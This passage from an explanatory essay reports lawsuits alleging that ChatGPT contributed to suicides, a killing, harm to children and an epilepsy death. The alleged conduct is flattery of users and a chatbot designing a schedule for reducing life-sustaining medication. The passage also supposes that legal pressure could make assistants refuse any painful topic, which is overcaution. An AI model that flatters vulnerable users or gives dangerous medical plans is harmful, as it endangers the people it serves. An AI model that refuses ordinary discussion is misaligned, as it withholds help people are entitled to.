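Lawsuits push the other way, because they make rare, severe harm costly even when an average rating hides it. Early in 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a later suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.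 The Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう lists an October 14 suit by eight US states, which allege that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI deceives their parents.

These are allegations, and not all of them concern flattery. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. Legal pressure may also make an assistant refuse to discuss anything painful. It may discourage staff from writing down their doubts, since plaintiffs may use them as evidence that the company knew of the danger, so a release process that requires written objections works only if the company protects the people who make them.
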